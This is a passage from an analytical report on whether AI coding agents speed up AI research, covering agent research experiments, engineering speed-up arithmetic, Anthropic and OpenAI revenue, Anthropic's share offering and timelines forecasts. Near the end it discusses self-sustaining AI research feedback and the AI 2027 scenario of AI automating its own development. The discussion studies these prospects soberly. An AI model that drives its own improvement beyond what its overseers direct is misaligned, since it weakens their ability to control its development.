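A repeat of the table-data question with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex had a similar result. That agent did better at finding a real dataset, but it spent its $3,000 budget in just over two days and had little left for testing its final idea or writing the paper.

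Commercial coding gives a model little practice at abandoning a failed approach. Customers who report a bug want it fixed, and AI developers choose training tasks that a model can solve at least occasionally. A model trained this way may learn to keep patching, which works well for fixing a refund page but badly when a research idea is wrong. This is a possible explanation, but Kirgis and colleagues disagreed about whether the cause was a lack of creativity, poor judgement or something else.

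The same team had earlier used a similar setup with an older model, Claude Opus 4.6, and that agent built and published an iPhone app without help. An app is the kind of product customers pay for, so an agent could deliver commercial software before a newer model could write an acceptable research paper.

Two papers are a very small sample, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written what they were grading. They had also spent months on their own answers and might have favoured them. Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge that some of the study's leaders are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself without limit. The agents also had to submit a paper, so they couldn't report that they had failed to find an answer. The strongest models weren't tested, partly because Anthropic had deliberately limited the AI research abilities of Fable 5. A company can therefore sell a model's coding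 skill while holding back some of its usefulness for research.

AI reviews like these could help developers improve agents. If a program can reliably tell good research from bad, developers can use its scores for reinforcement learning, as they use test suites for code. But both papers deserved rejection, so the experiment can't show whether the reviewers recognised bad work or would have rejected every paper.

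### Judgement inside a research session

When researchers supply a scoring rule, agents can do much better. In April 2026 Anthropic described an experiment on whether a weaker model can supervise a stronger one. The score measured how much of the gap was closed between the weak model's performance and that of a strong model trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23 percent of the gap in a week. A group of Claude agents closed 97 percent in 800 combined hours, using about $18,000 of computing. The agents designed every experiment, but people had chosen the problem and the scoring rule. The result also didn't transfer cleanly to full-sized models.

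The agents in that experiment could test each idea against a score and keep those that raised it, whereas the agents in the Kirgis study had to decide what would count as an answer. AI research includes both kinds of work. Kirgis and colleagues say they don't know how much of the progress at leading companies depends on answering open questions and how much on raising a known score. Anthropic argues that most progress is incremental, with people making something larger, seeing what breaks and fixing it. If that is right, skill at commercial coding is more useful to AI research than the two rejected papers suggest.

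Anthropic has also tried to measure smaller judgements. It found 129 moments in Claude Code sessions when its researchers went off in an unhelpful direction. It showed various models the work up to that point and asked them what to do next. Another Claude, which could see how the session turned out, then judged whether the model's or the researcher's choice was better. It picked Claude Opus 4.5's choice 51 percent of the time and Mythos Preview's 64 percent of the time.

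Those moments favour the model because Anthropic chose ones where the human had made a mistake. In 127 other moments when the researcher had chosen well, the models' suggestions won only about 20 percent of the time. At those rates, Mythos Preview would beat the researcher overall in everyday work only if more than about two-thirds of her choices were poor. The rise from 51 to 64 percent still suggests that newer models give better advice when a researcher is going wrong.

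People also often have to guide agents through longer research tasks at OpenAI. Between January and July 2026, success rates generally rose, but more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours involved at least one human intervention. OpenAI used an AI classifier to sort the tasks. Its figure counts a one-line correction the same as an hour of help, so it doesn't show how much time the agents saved researchers.

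OpenAI also sorted the text its agents produced by type of research work, using Epoch AI's breakdown. Code for research and infrastructure was the largest category in January. By August, every category had grown, with notable increases in technical help and the monitoring of runs. High-level planning still made up very little of the text. This fits the idea that agents help least with choosing a direction, but the amount of text may understate their help with planning, since a decision to drop a project may take one sentence while the project's code takes thousands of lines.

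### Does training on code improve other skills?

Coding skill might help research indirectly, if learning to program teaches a model to reason carefully about other subjects. *The Growing Pains of Frontier Models* (2026) compared 34 models on a software engineering test and on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions. Models that did better on one test usually did better on the other, with a correlation of 0.72, where 1 would be a perfect correlation. A model that scored 10 points higher on the software test typically scored about 5 points higher on GPQA.

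The pattern extends well beyond these two tests. *One Capability or Many?* (2026) found that a single underlying factor accounted for 74.5 percent of the variation in models' scores across many benchmarks. We'd expect this result if practice at code improved everything else, but also if developers with more computers trained larger models that were better at everything, and code had no special effect.

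Cursor compared three copies of Qwen3-Coder that differed only in their extra code training. That is the right design to separate these explanations, but Cursor measured only programming. A researcher could test for transfer by giving such copies the same later training and then asking them to choose between experimental designs or spot a flaw in a result. If the copy trained on the most code did no better, that would be good evidence against transfer. Another copy should be trained on an equal amount of other text in place of the extra code, because any additional training might help.

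The rejected papers are weaker evidence on this point. They show that strong coding skill doesn't guarantee good research judgement, but a model with less code training might have done even worse.

### Why faster engineering has a limit

Faster coding shortens only part of a research project, just as it shortens only part of making commercial software. Suppose a project takes ten weeks, half of it engineering. If agents make the engineering 10 times as fast, those five weeks shrink to half a week. The other five don't change, so the project takes 5.5 weeks and goes about 1.8 times as fast. In general,

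overall speed-up = 1 / ((1 − s) + s/k)

where s is the share of research time spent on engineering and k is how many times faster the engineering becomes. Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law. As k grows, s/k approaches zero and the speed-up approaches 1 / (1 − s). With s at one half, research can never go more than twice as fast.

| Share spent on engineering | Engineering 2 times as fast | 10 times | 50 times | Limit |
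|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 percent | 1.2 | 1.4 | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| 50 percent | 1.3 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 80 percent | 1.7 | 3.6 | 4.6 | 5 |

Raising the engineering speedup from 10 times to 50 times makes little difference unless engineering takes up most of the time. The share of time spent on engineering, s, matters much more, and the value of one half in the example is only an assumption. The share would also vary between people, since an engineer who keeps the computers running has a much higher s than a scientist who decides what to train.

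The parts that agents don't speed up can also grow. Anthropic's engineers now produce so much code that reviewing it has become a bottleneck. If the extra code in the ten-week project added a week of review, the project would take 6.5 weeks and the speed-up would fall from 1.8 to 1.5.

The formula leaves out the limit set by computing power. Suppose a team's computers can handle 100 experiments a month, but slow coding has held the team to 60. Agents that code faster can raise the number to 100, a gain of two-thirds, but no higher. To go further, the team needs more computers or experiments that use less computing. Agents can help reduce the computing each experiment needs, so Anthropic's training-code task matters for more than saving engineers' time. If agents halved that computing, the same computers could handle 200 experiments a month.

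OpenAI's researchers seem to have many uses for any computers that become free. After the company restricted work with its Astra models on 7 August 2026, those models' use of graphics processors in one kind of training fell 59 percent in the following week. Use by other models rose 17 percent, which offset about 85 percent of the drop. OpenAI also reports that the number of experiments per researcher reached a record that month, but it had added a lot of computing power since 2025, so coding agents can't be the only cause.

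Researchers can also rearrange their work, which the formula doesn't allow for. Suppose the ten-week project has five weeks of engineering, two of design and three of interpretation. Normally the researcher spends the two design weeks choosing which of five designs to test, because building all five by hand would take 25 weeks. With good agents, she could spend half a week listing all five and then test every one.

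If agents work 10 times as fast, that engineering takes 2.5 weeks and the whole project takes 6, slightly longer than the 5.5 weeks it would take if she chose one design carefully. If they work 50 times as fast, the engineering takes half a week and the project takes 4. That is 2.5 times as fast as the original project, above the supposed limit of 2, because she has replaced some of her judgement with experiments that agents can build quickly. She also needs about five times as much computing, and the example relies on the generous assumption that five sets of results take no longer to interpret than one.

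Rearrangement can have the opposite effect on measurements. People do more of whatever has become easier, including work that was hardly worth doing before, so their output can rise much faster than their progress. A comment on the blog of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, explains that the amount of code written is therefore a bad measure of progress. Researchers who worked faster at everything would write less code than ordinary researchers with AI, because they would spend more of their extra time on other things.

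### How AI companies use their own models

Counts of code are weak evidence that commercial skills carry over to research. Claude wrote more than 80 percent of the code Anthropic added to its main codebase in May 2026, up from a low single-digit percentage before Claude Code's preview. Anthropic's prospectus gives a figure of more than 90 percent for September, but this counts "contributions". Infobae points out that the prospectus doesn't define the term or explain how much of the code people had to correct.

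An engineer whose AI writes 90 percent of her code doesn't necessarily get ten times as much done. Suppose she used to write 100 lines a day and still does, while her agent adds 900. If 800 of the agent's lines are scripts and checks she would never have bothered with, the amount of important code has only doubled. A post from Redwood Research makes the same argument, with a guess that engineers whose AI writes 90 percent of their code become less than twice as productive.

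The amount of code written has also risen too fast to be a good measure of research progress. Anthropic reported that its typical engineer added 8 times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, and said this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain. Business Standard reports that the prospectus puts average code per engineer in the third quarter at more than 45 times the 2024 level. It's hard to believe that engineers became more than five times as productive in three months, though the two figures may use different methods, and a few very heavy users can raise an average without changing what is typical.

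How much researchers choose to use agents may be better evidence than how much code the agents write. In mid-August, the median member of OpenAI's research organisation used more than $600 of model time a day at customer prices. Together, the agents worked 3.1 eight-hour days for every day a person worked. Researchers probably wouldn't use tools so heavily if they didn't help at all. But OpenAI doesn't pay those prices, some of the work goes into failed attempts, and METR's first trial showed that experienced programmers can misjudge whether AI saves them time.

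Anthropic estimated that Claude led 26 percent of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1 percent in February. It based the estimate on Epoch AI's scale and records such as internal messages. "Led" means that Claude completed most of a task from a general request while a person supervised. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* adds that Claude at least collaborated on more than 90 percent of the work and did none of the measured work fully by itself.

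The 26 percent doesn't measure time saved. If that work had taken 26 percent of researchers' time and now took none, the formula would give a speed-up of 1.35. The real gain could be larger, because Claude also helps with most of the remaining work, or smaller, because supervision takes time.

Staff surveys give higher numbers. In March 2026, 130 people on Anthropic's research teams compared their output with Mythos Preview to what they would produce without AI, and the median estimate was about 4 times as much. If agents made engineering 10 times as fast and nothing else faster, engineering would have to take up 83 percent of their time to produce a fourfold gain. Anthropic expected the real gain to be somewhat lower. METR (2026) had objected to an earlier staff survey in the company's February risk report, citing its sample size, its framing of the questions and the difficulty of getting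 accurate answers to such surveys.

By August, Anthropic believed that AI was making its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026). In the formula, a company where engineering takes up half of research time would have a speed-up below 2 however much engineering improved. So would a company where engineering takes up 80 percent of the time and has become about two and a half times as fast. Better coding agents could make research at most twice as fast as it was without AI at the first company, but up to five times as fast at the second.

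## Will the demand last, and what do forecasts assume about it?

AI developers need computers to turn faster coding into faster research, and much of the money for those computers now comes from people who write software. That income became less certain in the second half of 2026. Anthropic's growth slowed, prices fell and employers began to limit their engineers' spending, while use of OpenAI's Codex grew quickly.

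### Anthropic's slower third quarter

Anthropic's revenue rose about 145 percent from the first to the second quarter of 2026 and about 47 percent from the second to the third (45 percent in early reports). Percentage growth usually slows as a company gets larger, but Anthropic also added fewer dollars. Revenue was $4.73 billion in the first quarter, according to company documents cited by Fortune (2026), then rose by $6.8 billion in the second and $5.4 billion in the third.

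The newsletter Understanding AI says demand for Claude Code may be nearing saturation. Huxiu argues that it may be, because the number of programmers is limited, the keenest have already signed up, and some use the product for more than ten hours a day. TickerTrends estimated that Claude Code's run-rate grew 5.2 percent in the four weeks to 10 August, compared with 20.8 percent for Codex, though the Codex figure relies on a guess about OpenAI's business sales.

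The blogger thezvi blames the products instead. Customers disliked several of Anthropic's models that summer, its data retention rules for Fable caused trouble, and OpenAI's Astra was impressive. OpenAI should have slowed down too if the market for coding agents were full, but sped up if customers were switching.

OpenAI's revenue growth sped up from 18 percent in the second quarter to nearly 50 percent in the third, when revenue reached $10 billion, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion*. The table shows the two companies' combined revenue, with OpenAI's first-quarter figure calculated from its later growth.

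| Quarter of 2026 | Anthropic | OpenAI | Together | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | $4.7 billion | $5.7 billion | $10.4 billion | |
| Second | $11.6 billion | $6.7 billion | $18.3 billion | $7.8 billion |
| Third | $17.0 billion | $10.0 billion | $27.0 billion | $8.7 billion |

Anthropic and OpenAI together added slightly more revenue in the third quarter than in the second, so Anthropic's growth probably slowed partly because customers shifted spending to OpenAI. The combined figure is rough because the two companies count sales through partners differently and half of OpenAI's revenue comes from consumers.

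OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, said that revenue from businesses doubled in the third quarter and now equals revenue from consumers, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited in *OpenAI第三季度营收预计增长50%，达到100亿美元* (杨, 2026). Business revenue therefore rose from about $2.5 billion to $5 billion and accounted for three-quarters of OpenAI's revenue growth. Friar credited coding and cybersecurity products, along with workplace agents called Dots, but gave no separate figure for coding.

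Investors paid for part of this growth. Jin writes in *OpenAI Continues to Suffer Heavy Losses as Revenue Rises to $10 Billion* that OpenAI cut the prices of its latest models to gain market share. The company's operating loss for the quarter was $10.9 billion, more than its revenue. Codex may lose some of its new users if OpenAI ever has to charge them what it costs to serve them.

Ehsan (2026), in *Anthropic Says Its Revenue Run Rate Jumped to an $81 Billion*, calculates that the company's run-rate rose about 14 percent in October. Three months at that pace would bring growth of 48 percent, about the same as in the third quarter. But a run-rate based on 28 days of use can jump because of one strong month, and Anthropic warns that its growth will slow, perhaps sharply.

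### The biggest customers

Meta and Microsoft, which have each spent heavily on Anthropic's models, are now pushing their staff to use in-house tools instead, according to Hindustan Times. Earlier in the year, some companies encouraged engineers to use as many tokens as possible, a practice known as "tokenmaxxing". Now companies of all kinds watch their AI bills and cap what engineers can spend.

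Anthropic's accounts are consistent with this. According to Sacra's figures, the five largest customers' share of revenue fell from about 29 percent in the first half of 2026 to 21 percent in the third quarter. If their share was the same in the first and second quarters, and the top five companies stayed the same, their spending rose 6 percent, from about $3.4 billion in the second quarter to $3.6 billion in the third, while everyone else's rose by more than 60 percent.

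On those assumptions, the slowdown came mostly from a few very large accounts. Smaller companies lack the engineers to build their own coding agents, so they may keep buying for longer. But they can still set budgets, and Anthropic depends on customers spending more each year. Sacra puts Anthropic's net revenue retention at about 900 percent, meaning existing customers spent roughly nine times as much as a year earlier. A company that went from $100,000 to $900,000 would have to spend $8.1 million the next year to keep up that pace. Few finance departments would approve that without clear evidence that the software was worth the money.

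### Cheaper models

Prices are falling quickly. OpenAI cut its prices to a fifth in July, and the price of processing text has fallen from $17 at the end of 2024 to 50 cents, according to figures from the research firm Morningstar cited by Yeni Şafak. Morningstar analyst Malik Ahmed Khan argues that even a further 90 percent cut wouldn't reduce total spending on AI as long as use keeps growing at its current pace. Use would have to grow tenfold to make up for such a cut. Agents make that possible, since one agent session can use a thousand times as many tokens as a chat answer, but each company's switch from chat to agents provides that increase only once.

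Open models add to the pressure. They trail the best closed models by about four months, according to an Epoch AI estimate that Yeni Şafak cites, and Moonshot sells Kimi K3.1 Pro at half the price of Claude Opus 5.5. Open models' share of text traffic on Vercel rose from 13 percent in April to more than half in August. Anthropic still collected most of the money spent there, so Vercel's customers seem to have moved routine work to cheap models and kept paying for Claude where mistakes are expensive.

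This division of work gives Anthropic and OpenAI a reason to train their models more on difficult software tasks. If a free model can fix the double discount in the online shop, an AI company can charge a high price only for something harder, such as rebuilding the whole checkout system over two days. Investors in both companies told Hindustan Times that they expect performance on tasks lasting hours or days to matter more as businesses use weaker models for simple work. Falling prices could therefore both shrink coding revenue and push training further toward long software projects.

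### The share offering

Investors still wanted Anthropic's shares. On 18 November the company sold 980 million of them at $83 each, raising $81.3 billion in the largest initial public offering on record, according to The National's *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price after volatile Nasdaq debut* (2026). A private sale to companies including Nvidia, Microsoft and Google raised another $26 billion.

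The shares closed at $97.17 on their first day. They closed below the offer price on their fourth day, according to finanzen.at's *Anthropic Stock Has Risen 4 Days in a Row* (2026), and reached about $117 in early December, according to cash.ch's *Anthropic plant KI-Labor*. These swings within three weeks are a poor guide to whether programmers will keep buying tokens.

Anthropic has ordered computing for a much larger business than it has now. It has promised to spend $900.9 billion, almost all of it on computing, and EconoTimes reports that $451.6 billion of this falls due by the end of 2030. That is more than $100 billion a year, while the company's revenue run-rate in October was $81 billion. Anthropic now has about $230 billion in cash, according to The Irish Times' *Anthropic shares jump 17% after record Wall Street listing* (2026).

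### The 2030 forecasts and programmers' wages

Goldman Sachs, a lead bank on the offering, projects $636 billion of revenue for Anthropic in 2030, according to Hindustan Times. William Blair, a bank that didn't work on the offering, projects $414 billion. OpenAI has told investors it is aiming for $446 billion.

Reports differ on Goldman's revenue figure. Stanciuc (2026), in *Goldman, a lead bank on Anthropic's IPO, sees $685B in revenue*, relays a Bloomberg report of $685 billion, of which $586 billion would come from businesses. All the versions come from Goldman, which was selling shares in Anthropic's IPO and earned more than $110 million in fees from it.

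The forecasts for the next year or two are less extraordinary. Goldman expects Anthropic's revenue to be about $52 billion in 2026, $136 billion in 2027 and $442 billion in 2029, according to ITHome's *高盛预计 Anthropic 2030 年营收突破 6000 亿美元，并跻身全球营收最高企业之列*. Anthropic could pass the 2026 figure without growing further, because it booked $33.2 billion in nine months and three more at October's rate would add about $20 billion. Thirteen analysts expect between $105 billion and $153.9 billion for 2027, according to *Anthropic Aktie*, an article on a German investor site. Anthropic itself reportedly forecast $190 billion to $200 billion for 2028.

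Programmers' pay gives a sense of how much of the 2030 revenue could come from code. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics counted about 1.65 million software developers in May 2024, with average wages of about $145,000 a year, or about $240 billion a year in total.

| Forecast for 2030 | Revenue | Compared with US developers' wages |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, by William Blair | $414 billion | 1.7 times |
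| OpenAI, its own target | $446 billion | 1.9 times |
| Anthropic, by Goldman Sachs | $636 billion | 2.7 times |
| OpenAI's target plus Goldman's forecast | $1,082 billion | 4.5 times |

An employer will rarely pay as much for a tool as for the person who uses it. Suppose that in 2030 employers spend a quarter as much on AI for each developer as they pay in wages. AI companies would then together earn $60 billion a year from employers of American developers. Most programmers work in other countries, usually for lower pay. If their combined wages were twice those of American developers, which is only a guess, the world total would be about $180 billion, or a sixth of what Anthropic and OpenAI would need between them.

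At the same rate of spending, the two companies would need customers whose staff earn $4.3 trillion to bring in $1,082 billion of revenue. That equals about two-fifths of the roughly $10.5 trillion that all American employees earned in 2024, according to the Bureau's figures. Software developers account for only 2 percent of American employees' pay.

The result also holds if coding's share of revenue only stays the same. Claude Code supplied roughly 22 percent of Anthropic's revenue in July. At that share, $636 billion in revenue would include $140 billion from Claude Code alone, equal to nearly 60 percent of American developers' wages.

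Spending on coding assistants could exceed programmers' wages, because cheaper software could lead people to order programs that nobody would have hired a programmer to write, such as a stock-keeping system for a single café. Benefits and pay rises would also make developers more expensive by 2030. But these additions would have to multiply the total several times over to close the gap. Most of the growth in the forecasts must come from other occupations. iProUP's *Anthropic prepara una salida a bolsa millonaria* (2026) lists drug discovery, legal and accounting analysis, and industrial automation alongside software among the uses Goldman expects.

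### Agents for people who don't program

AI companies already sell agents for other office work, and most of these are coding agents with a different interface. Suppose the online shop's bookkeeper has to match a month of refunds with the bank statement. With Anthropic's Cowork, she gives Claude access to a folder and her browser and describes the result she wants. The agent opens the statement, downloads the refund records, compares them by writing a short program she never has to see, and saves a spreadsheet with the mismatches marked.

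OpenAI's ChatGPT Work does similar jobs to Codex and draws on the same usage allowance. In June, according to Huxiu, Anthropic added Claude Tag, which it calls an evolution of Claude Code and aims at teams in customer service, product management and data analysis. OpenAI's equivalent for large companies is Dots. Codex users in June already included analysts, marketers, designers and bankers doing work other than programming.

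Anthropic's own staff give an early indication of how useful such agents are. Coding-agent sessions among non-technical employees rose from two a month in August 2025 to 90 in May 2026, according to the company's report on employment, summarised in Financial Express' *From AI agents to IPO ambitions*. Ninety is a large number only if it is an average per person. One sales representative built a dashboard for tracking deals in three to four hours.

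Output per employee rose between December 2025 and May 2026, according to the same report. Engineers submitted 5.1 times as many code changes, legal staff processed 3.1 times as many contracts, salespeople closed 1.7 times as many deals, and accounts staff processed 1.4 times as many invoices. These counts have the same weakness as lines of code, and salespeople and accounts staff at a fast-growing company have more to do with or without AI. Still, the gains were smallest where the work depends on other people's decisions or on business arriving from outside, as much of the world's office work does.

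Selling to these workers also takes more effort. A programmer can install an agent in a minute, but an insurer has to redesign how it handles claims. Anthropic and OpenAI have set up consulting businesses to help with such redesigns. A person familiar with Ode, Anthropic's venture with two private equity firms, told Hindustan Times that more than half of the clients whose processes Ode had redesigned had raised their profits by at least $10 million. The source may well have an interest in Ode's success, and clients who pay for a redesign are unusually willing to change.

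By August, Huxiu had found no product for other office workers that grew as fast as Claude Code did at first. One may have started to emerge in OpenAI's strong third quarter, but Friar mentioned Dots together with coding and cybersecurity, so we can't tell from her figures.

### Broad automation or research first

If most of the money lies outside software, AI companies might have little reason to concentrate on automating research. Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett made a version of this argument in *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D*, a March 2025 essay for Epoch AI. They were responding to the common view that AI will change the world mainly by making discoveries, such as cures for diseases and better designs for AI.

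They argue that research and development accounts for only a modest part of economic growth, and that much of the rest comes from giving workers more equipment and from improvements companies make as they go along. Ordinary work makes up most of the economy, so AI that can do it would be worth far more. They add that a researcher's job needs many abilities besides abstract reasoning, such as running equipment, managing projects and working with colleagues. By the time AI can do the whole job, it should be able to do many others, and companies will already be using it in them.

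The first step depends on how much AI speeds up research, as an invented example shows. In one economy, research raises output by 1 percent a year until AI makes it five times as effective, and output then grows by 5 percent a year. In a second economy, research still adds 1 percent a year, but AI takes over half of all ordinary work at almost no cost. The workers it frees do the other half, and output doubles. The first economy would take about 18 years to catch up with the second, or about four if AI made research 20 times as effective. Someone who expects a very large gain in research speed can therefore accept everything Erdil and Barnett write about the past but disagree with their forecast.

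Erdil and Barnett soon co-founded Mechanize, a start-up that reflected their view and later negotiated with Google over its technology. Although Mechanize was committed to broad automation, it started with programming, the occupation that AI research needs most.

The main reply to their argument is that an AI developer may automate its own research first, even if the larger market is elsewhere, because better research improves every product it sells. The gain from better products is much larger than the savings on salaries. Anthropic has about 5,300 employees, according to thezvi. If each cost $1 million a year (an invented and generous figure), replacing all of them would save $5.3 billion. A better model that raised sales by 10 percent would bring in $8.1 billion a year at October's run-rate, from programmers, lawyers and bookkeepers.

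An AI developer's own researchers are also easy customers. The developer needs no sales team to reach them, they can tolerate an agent that fails often, and those who find faults can correct the model. According to Anthropic's employment report, the agents its employees directed in August worked about six times as many hours as the employees did. In its research organisations the ratio was 19 to one. Anthropic's researchers clearly use agents far more than its other staff do, though hours of agent work don't measure useful results.

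Thezvi reads the prospectus as claiming that Anthropic will lose to its rivals if it doesn't use AI to improve AI. A company may exaggerate such a plan for investors, but this would be an odd claim to make if Anthropic really planned to sell to accountants and leave AI research to people.

The two positions conflict only over whether research can be largely automated before most other work. Most of the revenue could come from broad automation, as Erdil and Barnett expect, even if developers use coding agents on their own research years earlier. The agents that ran hundreds of experiments but wrote two papers that merited rejection are some evidence for Erdil and Barnett's view, since the agents lacked abilities they hadn't learned from programming.

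### How forecasters use coding and revenue

One milestone in the AI Futures Project's forecasts of AI development is the "automated coder", an AI system that could replace all the human programmers at a leading AI developer. One way to estimate when AI will become that capable is to extend the growth of AI companies' revenue until it reaches a level that only very capable AI could earn. Revenue has an advantage over test scores because customers pay for work that is useful to them, and a model can't raise revenue by memorising answers.

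The weakness is that small changes in the growth rate move the date by years. As an illustration, if the level were the $10.5 trillion that American employees earn, revenue would have to grow about 155-fold from Anthropic's third-quarter rate of $68 billion a year.

| Assumed growth | When revenue would reach $10.5 trillion |
|---|---|
| 144 percent a quarter, as in the second quarter of 2026 | early 2028 |
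| 47 percent a quarter, as in the third | late 2029 |
| Doubling every year | late 2033 |

Making this calculation in July and again in November would have given dates nearly two years apart. The revenue level is also arbitrary. An automated coder might arrive long before revenue reached that level, because companies need time to adopt new tools and falling prices could hold revenue down while AI became more capable.

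The group bases its own dates more on the length of the tasks that agents can complete, measured by how long the tasks take a skilled person. In the project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* of April 2026, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead estimate that this length doubles every 4 to 4.5 months. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the project, moved his middle estimate for the arrival of an automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028.

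Here too, the pace matters more than the starting point. An agent that can complete 16-hour tasks needs about seven doublings to reach tasks of 2,000 hours, roughly a year of full-time work. Seven doublings take about two years and eight months if task length doubles every 4.5 months, and more than five years if it doubles every nine months.

Some of the same forecasters had given coding a central role in *AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025. In it, a fictional company called OpenBrain trains its models above all to speed up AI research, and they master programming first. By March 2027 the company is running enormous numbers of copies of an AI that programs better than its best engineers, and its research on better training methods goes about four times as fast. Later that year, newer models take over research judgement as well, and progress accelerates much further.

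The fourfold gain is modest for an unlimited supply of excellent programmers because the scenario allows for bottlenecks. By the formula for the limits of faster engineering, faster coding alone could produce that gain only if engineering took up at least three-quarters of research time. Real developers were still some way short of it in August 2026, when Anthropic judged that AI was making its research less than twice as fast. In the scenario, OpenBrain sells its models and uses that success to raise money, but customers don't set its direction. This fits Anthropic's stated plan fairly well, but it is a poor match for OpenAI's change of course in the spring of 2026.

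The later part of the scenario requires each improvement in AI to speed up research on the next one enough to keep the process going. In September 2026, Cunningham and colleagues and the technology writer Ramez Naam both considered whether this feedback is already strong enough to sustain itself.

A simple calculation shows what that would take. Suppose better agents make research 10 percent faster, and the extra progress leads to agents that add another 5 percent, then 2.5 percent, and so on. Each gain is half the size of the one before, and together they come to 20 percent. In general,

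total gain = first gain / (1 − m)

where m is the size of each gain relative to the previous one. The formula works only when m is below 1. If m is 1.1, the gains are 10 percent, 11 percent, 12.1 percent and so on, and the process speeds up without outside help. Two things push m down: the easy improvements run out, and experiments need computers that faster programming can't supply.

Figures on how much faster research has become aren't enough to work out m, because a company whose research goes twice as fast may have made most of its progress by buying more computers. Naam is sceptical in *Where's the 'intelligence explosion'?*, where he reads OpenAI's results on real research tasks as flat, even though its models improved quickly on many other tests. If successive models aren't getting better at the research itself, each is doing little to speed up work on the next.

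### If coding revenue stalled

A stall would affect AI research mainly by limiting how many computers developers could buy, and at Anthropic that might take years. If Anthropic's entire revenue stopped growing at $81 billion a year, which is much worse than a stall in coding alone, it would take in $324 billion from 2027 to 2030. Adding its $230 billion of cash would give it $554 billion. The computing and other commitments due by the end of 2030 would take $452 billion. Sales and distribution would take about $62 billion if they stayed at 19 percent of revenue, as in the first half of 2026. That would leave around $40 billion, or $10 billion a year, for salaries and everything else, so Anthropic could just about pay for the computers it has already ordered.

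If demand stalled, Anthropic couldn't order much more computing than it has already committed to buy. Goldman's analysts expect the company to spend nearly $400 billion a year on computing by 2030, almost four times the yearly average of its existing commitments. That gap is just under two doublings, so if Anthropic would otherwise have doubled its computing every year, a stall would put it about two years behind by 2030. Researchers might make up part of the loss by using machines that were no longer needed to serve customers.

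A stall would hurt OpenAI much sooner. It lost $1.09 for every dollar of revenue in the third quarter, according to Gulf News' *OpenAI regains momentum with record $10b quarter*, so it depends on investors who expect rapid growth. Its hundred million paying subscribers would reduce the damage, but their payments don't cover its costs now.

The table applies this to each forecast, on the assumption that coding revenue stops growing in 2027.

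| Forecast | Where coding revenue comes in | Effect of a stall |
|---|---|---|
| Goldman's $636 billion for 2030 | One of several sources, and the largest proven one | Other occupations would have to supply nearly all the growth |
| Erdil and Barnett's broad automation | An early market among many | Little, unless agents for other work also stopped selling |
| Automated coder, from revenue growth | The main input, along with other sales | Later by years, even if models kept improving |
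| Automated coder, from task length | Indirect, through computing | Small for dates around 2028, larger for dates after 2030 |
| *AI 2027* | Helps OpenBrain to raise money | A slower second half, since the company would have fewer computers for experiments |
| Self-sustaining research feedback | Pays for computers that add to progress | Progress would fade if m is below 1 and continue if it is above |

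Whether a stall in revenue should change forecasts would depend on its cause. If open models drove prices down by 90 percent, revenue could stop growing while agents became more capable every month, and a forecaster who relied on revenue would wrongly push back the date of an automated coder. The same would happen if Meta, Microsoft and other large employers built their own agents. But employers might also stop buying because agents kept failing at projects longer than a few days, no matter how much the employers spent on tokens. Agents with that weakness couldn't replace a leading AI developer's programmers, so forecasts of an automated coder would have to move later.
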